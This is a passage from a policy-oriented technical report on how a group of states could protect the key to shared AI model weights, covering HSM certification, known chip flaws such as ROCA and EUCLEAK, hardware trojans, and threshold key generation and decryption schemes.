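Some groups of states may still decide to give every member the same HSM, made in one member state. Established makers have had years to find and fix ordinary mistakes, and a country's first HSM would probably contain many. An accidental flaw can expose the weight key as a deliberate one can, and more outsiders may be able to exploit it. Using one product also makes it easier to train staff, keep spare parts and restore backups. The price of the devices matters less, because even several different HSMs cost very little compared with an AI data centre.

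However, the supplier influences all n devices, so under the counting rule such a scheme gives no protection against it. The members should assume that the supplier can use or disable the key on its own. That may be acceptable if the supplier developed the model and already has the weights, as the United States would if it shared an American model with its allies. The supplier would then learn nothing new by using the key, and the HSMs would still protect the weights from outsiders.

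The supplier could still lock the other members out, which they joined largely to prevent. They can reduce this risk by keeping a second set of key shares in devices from other countries. To avoid weakening the scheme, the second set should need the same quorum as the first, and no member should be able to combine shares from both. If the supplier does not already have the weights, the case for using a single product is much weaker, because established makers in at least four other countries sell HSMs today.

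## Examining a device before it is accepted

The members can use ownership checks and parts lists to learn who could have subverted a device. To find out whether anyone has, they need to examine the device before it creates or receives a key. They can check its certificates, read its source code, have another state evaluate it, or cut open its chips. The Swiss army's signals office spent a year on a single Crypto AG machine without reaching a conclusion, and a modern HSM is much more complicated.

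### What certification laboratories test

Almost every HSM on sale has a certificate under FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria, or both. The United States and Canada jointly administer FIPS 140-3, a standard for cryptographic devices. An accredited private laboratory compares the results of the device's algorithms with known correct answers and checks that the device erases keys properly. At the higher of the standard's four levels, the laboratory also tests whether the casing resists and reacts to tampering. Common Criteria covers IT products of all kinds, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates.

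In a Common Criteria evaluation, the maker first writes a Security Target, which lists the product's security functions and the parts the laboratory will examine. Patel (2026), a former evaluator, explains in *SoK* that the laboratory examines nothing outside this document. In it, the maker can leave out features that customers rely on, or declare that another system will handle a security function. The certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and the laboratory's full technical report stays unpublished.

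The maker also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Patel recounts that researchers still defeated one certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. He worked at a single American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, so his account is good evidence of how evaluations go wrong but not of how often they do.

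For a custody body, the most useful part of certification is the entropy assessment, which examines the physical noise used to generate the device's random numbers. The laboratory needs the raw noise, because output that an algorithm has processed looks random even when the noise is poor. NIST's method requires at least a million consecutive samples, which Patel reports makers often cannot supply. The noise source may be in a chip from another company that will not disclose its design, and the finished product often has no way to output raw noise. The members should demand access to the raw noise in the purchase contract. This would let the laboratory detect a weak noise source, but a subverted device could still give the examiners real noise and use predictable numbers for its keys.

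Certification mostly checks whether a product does what its maker claims, so it is a poor way to catch a dishonest maker. A device that leaks keys only after a secret command would behave normally in every test. The laboratories that validated dozens of products with Dual_EC were correct under their own rules, because the products did what the standard required. The laboratory that validated Juniper's firewall also missed an ordinary programming mistake that disabled one of the firewall's two random number generators.

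### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

Certification laboratories also missed ROCA, a flaw in how a software library on Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys. An RSA key consists of two large secret prime numbers, p and q. The public key contains their product, N, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work out p and q from N.

Finding a large prime takes a small chip many attempts, so Infineon used a shortcut. Ansper (2017) gives the form of the resulting primes:

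p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M).

For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes and is the same in every chip. Only k and a vary. A number of this form is never divisible by any of those 126 primes, which saves the chip much of the testing. But most primes do not have this form, so the chip could never produce them.

The restriction is visible in the public key. Dividing 65537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, and dividing its square by 11 leaves 1, so its successive powers alternate between 10 and 1. The primes p and q therefore also leave 1 or 10, as does their product N. For a sound key, all ten remainders from 1 to 10 are equally likely. When divided by 37, an Infineon key leaves only 1, 10 or 26, three of the 36 possible remainders. A sound key would meet both conditions by chance about once in 60 times (2/10 × 3/36), and checking a few more primes practically rules out a coincidence.

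The same restriction lets an attacker calculate p. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s how to find p quickly from its remainder modulo a sufficiently large number. For a 2048-bit key, that number must be about 512 bits long. M is about 970 bits long, so the attacker can leave out many of its prime factors and the result will still be large enough. This greatly reduces the number of possible remainders, which the attacker tries one by one.

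Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, the researchers who discovered the flaw, estimated what this would cost on rented computers:

| Key length | Longest time on one processor core | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $40–80 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $20,000–40,000 |

The work is easy to divide, so a thousand cores would break a 2048-bit key in less than two months. These estimates were probably too high. Bernstein and Lange (*Reconstructing ROCA*, 2017) worked out the attack within a week from the researchers' first, incomplete announcement. Their version was 5 to 25% faster. According to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017), they also thought graphics cards might reduce the average cost to about $2,000 in energy.

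The flaw had been in certified chips since at least 2012. Infineon said the BSI, Germany's IT security authority, had certified the method and nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification. According to Bernstein and Lange, the method apparently never had a public review. The discoverers blamed this partly on Common Criteria, which awards extra points when attackers would find it hard to obtain the design. A maker can therefore score higher by keeping its method secret from the researchers most likely to find a mistake.

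Bernstein and Lange also said that a weakness of this kind could be deliberate, because the maker could plausibly call it an oversight, but they offered no evidence that it was deliberate.

Estonia had put these chips in its identity cards, which people use to sign documents and log in to public services. On 3 November 2017 it suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 of them, including 95% of those in electronic use, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw. The cards' software contained more than one cryptographic library, so an update could move them off the faulty one. The authority's later review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), put the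 number of affected chips at one billion or more worldwide. It also noted that Estonia had expected a warning from the vendor or through international channels, but had relied on information from the researchers instead.

The researchers found ROCA by studying large numbers of keys that the chips had generated, without opening a chip or seeing its program. The members of a custody body can do the same at little cost. They should have every type of device generate many thousands of keys, then check those keys for patterns. This test matters for the RSA keys that an HSM might use to sign messages or encrypt backups. ROCA would not have directly affected the weight key, because that key contains no primes.

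### EUCLEAK and eighty evaluations

A second flaw in Infineon's security chips lasted even longer, about 14 years. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) found that the chips leaked their secret signing keys through electromagnetic radiation. During those years the chips went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at one of the two highest levels for resistance to attack.

The attack recovers the secret random number used in an ECDSA signature, which, as described earlier, reveals the permanent signing key. The chip has to calculate this number's inverse to sign, and the time Infineon's program took to do this varied slightly with the number. Roche placed a small probe over the chip, recorded its electromagnetic radiation, and used the timing to work out the number and then the key.

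An attacker needs access to the chip for a few minutes. The calculation that followed took a day, though Roche thought further work could cut this to less than an hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, but believed the cheaper one in his basic equipment would have been enough. Discovering the attack took him two years and required a second product with a similar chip, which let him load known keys and compare the radiation with the right answer. Infineon confirmed in July 2024 that it had repaired the library.

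An HSM's casing would make this attack harder, because the attacker would have to get a probe close to the chip without setting off the sensors. But a state that hosts other members' devices has much more time than a thief who borrows someone's security key for a few minutes.

The 80 evaluations were not independent in the usual sense, because many of them examined closely related chips with the same library and the laboratories followed the same method. A custody body should therefore not count each certificate as separate evidence. It would learn more from one team with no connection to the earlier evaluations and enough time to try something new.

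### The British centre that examined Huawei equipment

Examiners can learn much more from a device's source code than from its behaviour. The longest public experiment in reading a foreign maker's code began in 2010, when the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, to examine the equipment it sold to British telephone companies. The centre's few dozen specialists had British security clearances, but Huawei employed them. After a review in 2013, the government kept this arrangement, partly because Huawei's own employees could get full access to its code and designers. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, supervised the centre and published annual reports.

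The centre found hundreds of vulnerabilities, most of which looked like poor engineering. In 2019 the board reported that one version of the software for a mobile base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common cryptographic library, in four different versions. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. But such code would be a good place to hide a deliberate defect, because examiners who found it would take it for another mistake.

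The board reported a more basic problem in 2018. The centre still could not confirm that the source code it had examined was exactly the code running in British networks. A program called a compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the machine code that runs on the device. Compiling the source code again did not reliably give the same machine code, because Huawei's build process was too complicated and poorly controlled. For two years in a row, the board said it could offer only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks.

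Examination also stopped being enough when the supply chain changed. In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components, and that they could not vouch for the redesigned products. In July the British government ordered telephone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

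An HSM is easier to examine than a base station because it does much less, so a small team could realistically read all of its code. The members would need the right to read it before they buy, and no member should accept a review done only by the maker's employees.

### Matching source code to the finished program

A reproducible build is a known solution to the difficulty in Banbury. The maker fixes everything that can affect the result, including the compiler version, the order of the files, and any dates the compiler would otherwise insert. Anyone who then compiles the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Each member can compile the source on its own computers and compare its file with the maker's, excluding the maker's digital signature.

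Reproducible builds would have exposed an intruder who altered a program after the maker had approved its source, but not Juniper's intruder, who changed the source code itself. They are also reliable only if the compiler has not been subverted. The American computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it compiles and leave no trace in their source code. Members can reduce this risk by also building the compiler with a second compiler from an unrelated maker.

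The examiners must also confirm that the approved program is the one inside the device. The owner of an HSM normally cannot read its memory, and the examiners cannot rely on the device's report of what it is running, because that report comes from the hardware under examination. One option is to open a few devices and read their memory chips directly. If the maker has encrypted the memory, the maker would have to give the examiners the key for those devices.

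Reading code is slow, and careful reviewers miss errors such as the faulty counter in Juniper's firewalls. Checkoway and colleagues suggest mechanically recording which parts of a program run. This might have revealed that the firewalls' second random number generator never ran.

AI systems can now do part of this work. In January 2026 the OpenSSL project repaired twelve vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE said its AI system had found all of them. Many people had already read the code, some of which dated from the 1990s. Most of the flaws were errors in handling malformed data, which are easier to confirm than a deliberate weakness in key generation because the program visibly crashes or corrupts its memory. An AI system might recognise that a generator's constants could hide a backdoor, as Ferguson and Shumow did with Dual_EC, but it could not tell from the code whether anybody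 knew the secret number needed to use it. The tools are cheap enough for every member to run its own review, which is better than relying on a shared tool that another member could also tamper with.

### Evaluation by a second state

Governments already have rules for approving one another's cryptographic products. Under the EU Council's 2013 security rules, a national authority in one member state first evaluates and approves a product that protects EU classified information. A qualified authority from another member state that had no part in designing or making the product must then evaluate it again. The depth of the second evaluation depends on how secret the information is. The Council can grant temporary approval without the second evaluation when there is an urgent operational need.

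This rule addresses the main weakness of commercial certification, because the second state doesn't depend on the maker for income and has its own secrets to protect. Its experts may also know attacks that commercial laboratories don't. But only a few EU countries have an authority that qualifies, so a small member of a custody body would probably have to rely on a larger member and trust that state's honesty as well as its skill.

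NATO relies on one agency, SECAN, to evaluate cryptographic equipment for its more highly classified information. SECAN operates from within the NSA and has some of the best codebreakers in the world to look for flaws. But this arrangement also gives the United States a close look at its allies' equipment, while they do not get the same view of American designs. An evaluator that finds a flaw can report it, or keep it secret and use it. The NSA's record with Crypto AG, including the rigged Aroflex it helped to make for Türkiye, shows that this risk is real even among allies.

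A custody body could adapt the EU's rule by requiring evaluations from two states outside the intelligence alliances of the maker's country and sharing both reports with every member. If one evaluator kept a flaw to itself, the other might report it. Among Forethought's nine founding members, Japan and South Korea would be natural evaluators for American, Canadian and German devices, since neither belongs to the Five Eyes or Maximator. But both are close American allies, and the United States might press them to keep quiet about a flaw in an American device.

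The evaluators should also examine whole devices, including the circuit boards, where an added component can be small enough to escape notice. IHP, a German research institute, worked on a study of manipulated hardware for the BSI. Its researchers showed BSI staff where an attacker could alter a laptop's main board, and the changes they made were invisible to the naked eye. X-ray images and a comparison with the maker's parts list can reveal some added components.

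### Comparing a chip with its design

An attacker can also change the chip itself. Most chip companies send their designs to another company's factory, which could add or replace some of the circuitry. Engineers call a malicious change like this a hardware trojan.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well examiners can find such changes by comparing a finished chip with its design. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, with features from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Since they could not alter finished chips, one of them made ten small changes to the design file for each chip. The rest of the team then looked for differences between chip and file, without knowing what to look for. The member who made the changes had designed the chips as part of his doctoral research, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in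 microchips*.

A chip's logic consists of small standard circuits called cells, which lie in its lowest layer. The examiners ground and etched away the silicon from the back until they reached this layer, then photographed it in thousands of sections with an electron microscope. Software joined the images and aligned them with the design file. It then checked for added cells by looking for electrical contacts where the design had inactive filler cells, and for replaced cells by comparing each cell with a reference image of the same type.

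| Chip generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging and analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 36 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 26 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 58 |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 40 |

They found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms, so a clean room would help, and so would a better microscope. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Replaced cells are harder to see than added cells because the new cell occupies the same space as the old one.

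The results are encouraging for HSMs, whose security chips often come from older generations. Roche gives 40 nanometres as the most common feature size for smart-card chips. But the images covered only one to two square millimetres of each chip. At the speed achieved for 28-nanometre chips, imaging a 25-square-millimetre security chip would take about five or six weeks, and imaging an 800-square-millimetre AI chip would take more than three years. AI chips also have much smaller features, so the method would probably miss more changes. Using several microscopes could shorten the work, but the examined chip is unusable afterwards.

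The comparison also assumes that the design file contains no trojan. If the designer put one there, the chip will match the file. The members therefore have to examine the design as well, which raises the same problems as reviewing source code. Chip makers guard these files closely, so a custody body would have to obtain them under its contract.

Designers can lay out a chip so that the factory has less opportunity to alter it, but this offers limited protection. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 designers in all, tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts had weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

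### Trojans that leave the circuit's shape unchanged

Some changes do not alter the shape of any cell. To make a transistor, a factory adds traces of other elements to the silicon, which determine how the transistor conducts. This step is called doping. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could change the doping of a few transistors so that a circuit always gave the same output, without changing its wires or other visible structures.

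"Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans" (2013) shows how changes to transistor doping could weaken the published design of a random-number generator that Intel used in its processors. The generator produces its output by encrypting a counter under a 128-bit key. Both the counter and the key normally come from physical noise. In the altered version, the key and most of the counter are constants that the attacker knows. Only 32 bits remain unpredictable, so the attacker has to try about 4.3 billion possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. The output still passes statistical tests, as did the output of the rigged generators described earlier.

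Intel's generator also tests itself by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit summary of the result with a stored value. Becker and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can pass this test by trying different constants on a computer, before the chip goes into production, until one gives the right summary. This takes a few billion attempts. They did not build the altered generator, and nobody has reported finding such a trojan in a commercial chip.

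A check like the one by Puschner and colleagues would probably miss this change, because it compares visible structures. However, Japanese researchers showed in 2014 that differences in doping appear as differences in brightness under an electron microscope if examiners first expose the right layer. Examiners can therefore detect the trojan, but only if they prepare the chip with this possibility in mind. Mavroudis and colleagues consider detection in general an arms race that favours the attacker, and cite a trojan built from analogue circuitry that evaded the defences known at the time.

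### Opening some devices and using the others

Cutting a chip open to examine it destroys it, so the members cannot do this to the devices they intend to use. Nuclear disarmament planners have faced a similar problem. Inspectors need a measuring device to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the host worries that the device might record secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host might have rigged it. One proposal, which Britain and Norway studied together from 2007, is to build several identical devices. The inspectors choose some at random to take away and examine, and use others for the measurement. The builder does not know in advance which ones the inspectors will open.

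For HSMs, suppose that 2 of 20 devices are rigged and the members open 5 at random. The chance that they miss both is

(15/20) × (14/19) ≈ 0.55,

because the first rigged device must be among the 15 unopened ones, and the second among the remaining 14 of the other 19. The chance of opening at least one is therefore about 45%. It rises quickly if the attacker has to rig more devices:

| Devices opened out of 20 | At least one rigged device opened, if 2 are rigged | If 6 are rigged |
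|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 52% |
| 5 | 45% | 87% |
| 10 | 76% | 99.5% |

A quorum makes these odds much better for the members. Under a 6-of-9 rule, an attacker who wants to steal the weight key from the stored shares needs at least six rigged devices in use. Suppose all 20 devices come from one maker, and the members choose at random which five to open, which nine to use, and which six to keep as spares. A maker that rigs only six devices is unlikely to have all of them in use. If it rigs more, the members are more likely to open one. Its best choice is to rig nine, which succeeds with a probability of 1.4%.

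If one of the 20 devices creates the whole key, the maker needs only that device to be rigged. Rigging three of the 20 raises its chance of success to about 8%. Sampling is almost useless for AI chips, because one rigged chip can expose the weights. If one chip in a shipment of 10,000 is rigged and the members open 100, they have a 1% chance of finding it.

The choice of which devices to open has to be random, and the members should make it after delivery, using the same method as for the seeds of new elliptic curves. From then on, they should keep the unopened devices under joint seal. This protects them well against someone tampering with particular devices in transit. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe NSA staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding hidden components, and sending the packages on to the customer.

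Sampling fails when the flaw is in the shared design. All 20 devices are then rigged, so the members are certain to open a rigged one, but comparing it with the others or with the design reveals nothing because they all match. If the examiners have a 10% chance of recognising the flaw in the first device, opening four more identical devices barely raises that chance. EUCLEAK and ROCA were both flaws of this kind. Against a maker that has subverted its own design, the members would do better to have five teams examine one device using different methods than to have a single team examine five.

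## Generating and using a key so that no single device controls it

Because even a careful examination can miss a flaw, the members of a custody body should generate and use their key in a way that remains safe if some of their devices are subverted. They can do this because a number made by combining several sources of randomness is unpredictable as long as one of those sources has not been subverted.

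### Combining random numbers

Suppose three devices each contribute four random bits. The members combine them by exclusive-or, which adds the bits in each column modulo 2:

| Device | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 |
| 2 | 0110 |
| 3 | 0111 |
| Result | 1010 |

If one company built devices 1 and 2, it may know that their contributions combine to 1101, but this does not help it predict the result. Each of the sixteen possible results corresponds to exactly one contribution from device 3, so if device 3 chose its bits at random, all sixteen results are equally likely. The same is true for 256 bits and for any number of devices, as long as at least one device chooses its bits at random, and the members don't need to know which one.

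The method fails if a device can receive the others' values before sending its own. If the first two values combine to 1101, the third device can force the result 0000 by sending 1101, or force any other result, even if the other two devices follow the method correctly.

Commitments prevent this. Each device first publishes a single hash of its contribution and a long random string. The devices reveal their contributions and strings only after all the hashes have arrived, and everyone checks them against the hashes. The last device therefore has to choose its bits before it knows the others, and it cannot later find different bits that give the same hash. The random string matters when the contributions are short, because without it anyone could hash all sixteen possibilities and see which one matched.

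A subverted device could still copy another device's commitment without knowing its contents, and later copy the revealed values too. Two equal contributions cancel out, so if device 3 copied device 1, the result would be device 2's contribution alone, 0110, and whoever controlled devices 2 and 3 would know it. To stop this, each device includes its own name in the hash, so a copied commitment contains the wrong name.

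This procedure suits numbers that can become public, such as the seed for a new elliptic curve or a number used to choose which HSMs to cut open. For a secret key, the contributions must also stay secret.

### Creating key shares without a whole key

If every device keeps its contribution secret, the contributions are already key shares, but all n members have to take part whenever the key is used. For a smaller quorum, the members can use a method that the Danish cryptographer Torben Pedersen published in 1991. It builds on Shamir's straight line, but every member's HSM chooses its own line instead of one device choosing a line for everyone.

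In this 2-of-3 example, members A, B and C are at positions x = 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic is modulo 19, to match the small elliptic curve from the explanation of Dual_EC, where the point Q = (5, 1) has nineteen multiples. Each HSM picks a random line whose height at x = 0 is its contribution to the key. It then sends each of the other members the line's height at that member's position, encrypted so that only the recipient can read it. Each HSM adds the two heights it receives to the height of its own line at its own position.

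| Line chosen by | Line | Sent to A | Sent to B | Sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 3x | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| B | 9 + 7x | 16 | 4 | 11 |
| C | 11 + 2x | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Key share (sum) | | 17 | 10 | 3 |

The three lines add up to another line, 5 + 12x, and the key is 5, its value at x = 0. No device has calculated this number. Any two members could recover it, as in the earlier example. The line changes by 10 − 17 = −7 from A's share to B's, which is 12 modulo 19. Subtracting that change from A's share gives the key, 17 − 12 = 5.

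A subverted HSM might send a wrong number, which would leave the members with inconsistent shares. To let the others check, each HSM also publishes its contribution and its slope, both multiplied by Q. For A these are 4Q = (3, 1) and 3Q = (10, 6). B received the number 10 from A, so it calculates 10Q and compares it with 4Q + 2 · 3Q. Both are (7, 11), so the number is correct. On a real curve, nobody can work out the contributions from these points.

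Adding the points also gives the members a joint public key, 4Q + 9Q + 11Q = 24Q, which is 5Q = (9, 16). Anyone can encrypt data with it, but no device contains the matching private key, 5.

### The bias in Pedersen's scheme

In Pedersen's scheme, the members publish the points before they decide whose contributions count. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) showed in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* that an attacker who controls a few members can use this order to bias the key.

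Suppose C tries to make the first coordinate of the public key even. It deliberately sends A a wrong number, and A complains. By then C has seen all the points, and it can either publish the right number or stay silent and let the others exclude it. With C's contribution, the public key would be (9, 16), whose first coordinate is odd. Without it, the key would be 4Q + 9Q = 13Q = (16, 4), whose first coordinate is even, so C stays silent. Because C can choose between two keys, its chance of getting an even first coordinate is about 75% instead of 50%.

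This does not reveal the private key to C. Three cheating members could choose among eight keys, a small advantage when there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. But the security proofs of many cryptographic methods assume that the key is uniformly random, so they don't apply when the key is biased. Gennaro and colleagues proved that Pedersen's scheme is still good enough for some uses, including a shared form of Schnorr signatures. *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* later gave a similar proof for a class of encryption methods.

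Gennaro and colleagues also designed a scheme without the bias. Each HSM first commits to its line in a way that reveals nothing about it, not even the points. The members then decide whom to exclude, and only afterwards publish the points. If a member refuses to publish, the others reconstruct its contribution from the numbers it has already sent them and include it anyway. This takes more communication than Pedersen's scheme, but the difference would hardly matter to a custody body because it rarely generates keys.

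Many other schemes have appeared since then, but Katz reports in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that most of those he considered let a single dishonest participant bias the key or prevent the others from generating one. He also proved that no scheme with only one round of messages can avoid bias, whatever the participants prepare beforehand. The members should therefore be suspicious of a product that advertises key generation in a single round.

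### Decrypting with shares

The members also need to use the private key without assembling it. ElGamal encryption, a method from the 1980s, lets them do this.

The computer that first encrypts the model weights picks a random point M and hashes it to get the 256-bit weight key. It then encrypts M with the joint public key. In this example, M is 6Q = (16, 13).

To encrypt M, the computer picks a random number, say 2, and stores two points beside the weight files. One is 2Q = (6, 3). The other is M plus twice the public key, 6Q + 10Q = 16Q = (10, 11). To recover M, somebody has to calculate 10Q and subtract it. The private key would do this, because 5 · 2Q = 10Q, but A and B can get the same result from their shares:

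1. A's HSM multiplies (6, 3) by its share, 17, and gets 34Q = 15Q = (3, 16).
2. B's HSM multiplies (6, 3) by its share, 10, and gets 20Q = Q = (5, 1).
3. The computer that will decrypt the weights doubles A's point and subtracts B's, which gives 30Q − Q = 29Q = 10Q.
4. It subtracts this from (10, 11) and gets 16Q − 10Q = 6Q, which is M.

Step 3 works because a line's height at x = 0 is twice its height at x = 1, minus its height at x = 2. Here that is 34 − 10 = 24, which is 5 modulo 19.

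The computer obtains M, and so the weight key for this model, but it cannot compute the shares or the private key from the points it received. Any other models the custody body has encrypted with the same public key remain safe. A member that objects to a request does not send its point.

### A module built from 120 untrusted chips

In 2017, Mavroudis and colleagues built a hardware module called Myst on these principles. Its circuit board carries 120 programmable smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, and the three chips in each group come from different makers. The chips communicate through a controller that the design also treats as untrusted, so they sign their messages and encrypt the confidential ones.

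The design's main assumption is that at least one chip in each group has not been subverted. Even if all three chips are subverted, the group is safe as long as the parties behind them do not all cooperate. The design also assumes that the software on the chips is sound and that the operator has chosen makers with separate supply chains.

To generate a key, each chip picks a secret number, multiplies a fixed point by it, and publishes a hash of the resulting point. When all the hashes have arrived, the chips reveal their points, check them against the hashes, and add them up to get the public key. Without the hashes, a subverted chip could wait to see the other points before choosing its own. On the small curve, suppose two honest chips reveal 4Q and 9Q, which add up to 13Q = (16, 4). The subverted chip can then calculate (6, 3) − (16, 4) = (13, 7) and present this as its point. This makes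 the public key (6, 3), or 2Q, so the subverted chip can decrypt everything alone with the private key 2.

Decryption works as in the example with A and B, except that all three chips have to take part. To generate random numbers, each chip sends the user's computer an encrypted contribution, and the computer combines them and hashes the result.

Signing uses Schnorr signatures, which suit this purpose because they consist of sums. Each chip picks a random number rᵢ and publishes the matching point. The computer adds these points together and hashes the sum with the message to get a number e. Each chip then returns

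rᵢ − xᵢe,

where xᵢ is its share of the private key. Added together, the answers form an ordinary signature by the whole group. A chip must never use the same rᵢ twice, because the difference between two such answers is xᵢ multiplied by a known number, which gives away the share. Each chip therefore derives rᵢ from a stored secret and a counter, and refuses any counter value it has already used.

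| Operation | Measured time | Effect of adding chips to a group |
|---|---|---|
| Key generation | 303 ms longer with three chips than with one | About 90 ms for each chip |
| Decryption | 119 ms | Less than 1% |
| Signing | 517 ms, after 169 ms of preparation | None |

Decryption and signing hardly slow down because the chips work in parallel. Signing takes longer than decryption mainly because, with the cards' standard software, the team had to run some of the calculations on the general processor instead of the faster cryptographic one. With all 40 groups working, the board performed 315 decryptions or 77 signatures a second. A custody body, which might decrypt a weight key a few times a day, would need only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

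Mavroudis and colleagues report the overhead in running time rather than money. The number of chips to buy grows in proportion to group size, while the chance that all of them are subverted shrinks exponentially. If each chip independently had a 10% chance of being subverted, all the chips would be subverted in one three-chip group in a thousand. But makers that share parts or answer to the same state are not independent.

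All three chips in a group have to take part, so any one of them can stop the group from working. The team accepted this because a stopped chip is easy to notice and replace, while a leak may go unnoticed for years. Several groups can hold the same key, which protects against chips wearing out but not against a maker that shuts its chips down on purpose, since every group contains one of that maker's chips. A custody body whose members joined to secure their access to a model would do better with a quorum smaller than the full set of chips.

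To copy a key to another group of chips, each Myst chip splits its share among all the chips in the new group, which then add up the pieces they receive. If each chip passed its whole share to a single new chip, a dishonest maker with chips in both groups could receive one share in the old group and a different one in the new group. The members could use Myst's method to move a key from old HSMs to new ones without assembling it.

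Signing is the weakest part of the design. The security proof covers only a small, fixed number of signatures, and its guarantee weakens with each one. Cryptographers have since broken several similar schemes, so a custody body should use a newer scheme, such as FROST, to sign its approvals and logs.

### A second machine that checks the randomness

Myst protects a key by dividing it. True2F, the system for login security keys by Dauterman and colleagues, leaves the whole key in one device but has the user's browser make sure that the device chose it properly. On the small curve, they would generate a key like this:

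1. The browser picks a random number, say 6, and sends the security key a commitment to it.
2. The security key picks its own number, say 8, and sends back 8Q = (13, 7).
3. The browser reveals the 6 and calculates the public key, 8Q + 6Q = 14Q = (9, 1).
4. The security key checks the commitment and stores 8 + 6 = 14 as the private key.

The security key had to choose its number before it received the 6, and the browser had to commit to the 6 before it received the point, so neither could control the result. The browser has the public key, (9, 1), but not the private key, 14. If the security key later used a different private key, its signatures would not match the public key.

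The two machines repeat this procedure for the random number in each signature, and the browser checks that the signature uses the agreed number. One loophole remains because every ECDSA signature has a second valid form, and a malicious security key could leak one bit by choosing between the two. The browser therefore picks one at random before passing the signature on.

With these checks, a complete login took the user 171 milliseconds instead of 147, and registering with a new website took the device 109 milliseconds instead of 64. The system ran new software on the same hardware that Google's employees already used. HSMs have faster processors, so their makers could probably add such checks through an update too.

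An attacker has to subvert both machines to steal the key. In a custody body, one member could build the HSM and a member outside its alliances could build the machine that checks it. The owner of the HSM would not have to trust the second member with any secrets, because the checking machine never has access to the private key.

A member that distrusts all electronic generators could produce the checking machine's number by rolling an ordinary die 100 times, which gives about 258 bits of randomness, and entering the results in step 1.

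### Reverse firewalls

The browser in True2F is a cryptographic reverse firewall, a modern version of the active warden that removes hidden information from a device's messages. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, set three requirements. The firewall must not disturb a device that works correctly. It must keep the protocol as secure as it would be with a correct device, no matter how the actual device behaves. And it must prevent the device from leaking anything to the outside.

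ElGamal encryption shows how a firewall can do this. A subverted device could hide information in its choice of random number, which was 2 in the earlier example. The firewall picks its own random number, say 3, and adds 3Q to the first point and three times the public key, 15Q, to the second. This changes the pair (6, 3) and (10, 11) to (9, 16) and (0, 11). The new pair still decrypts to M, because 12Q − 5 · 5Q = −13Q = 6Q, but the device's choice is no longer visible.

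The firewall needs only the public key for this, so a dishonest firewall learns no more than an eavesdropper on the line would. Members can place several firewalls in a row, and only one of them has to work correctly. In a nine-member custody body, each of the other eight members could put its own firewall in front of an HSM. A dishonest firewall could still block messages, so each extra one is another point where a member could interrupt the system.

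Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz also found a way to convert any protocol into one in which firewalls prevent leaks to an eavesdropper. In *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs*, Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen applied the idea to joint calculations by several parties, which include distributed key generation. They note that research in this field typically assumes that a subverted device still appears to do its job. This assumption fits a device built to spy better than it fits one built to cause a breakdown.

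### The state of standards in 2026

Threshold schemes divide a key among several parties, who can use it without reassembling it. Companies that hold cryptocurrency for customers already use these schemes to sign payments, but a custody body would find few standards for its HSM makers to follow.

NIST began to collect candidate threshold schemes in 2026 and published the final version of its call on 20 January. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandao and Peralta, 2026) describes a process that leads to a report on the submitted methods and perhaps to recommendations, so standards would come later, if at all. Teams must first present a preview of their plans, then submit a complete package with a technical specification, an open-source reference implementation, test results, and notes on patents.

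According to NIST, teams presented 26 previews in January, 10 in July, and 24 between 30 September and 13 October. NIST had said it would confirm the deadlines for complete submissions only after the last round. Judging by the teams' own categories, 40 of the 60 previews deal with signatures. Only seven deal with public-key encryption, which the members would need to protect a weight key, and three with symmetric encryption, which protects the weight files themselves.

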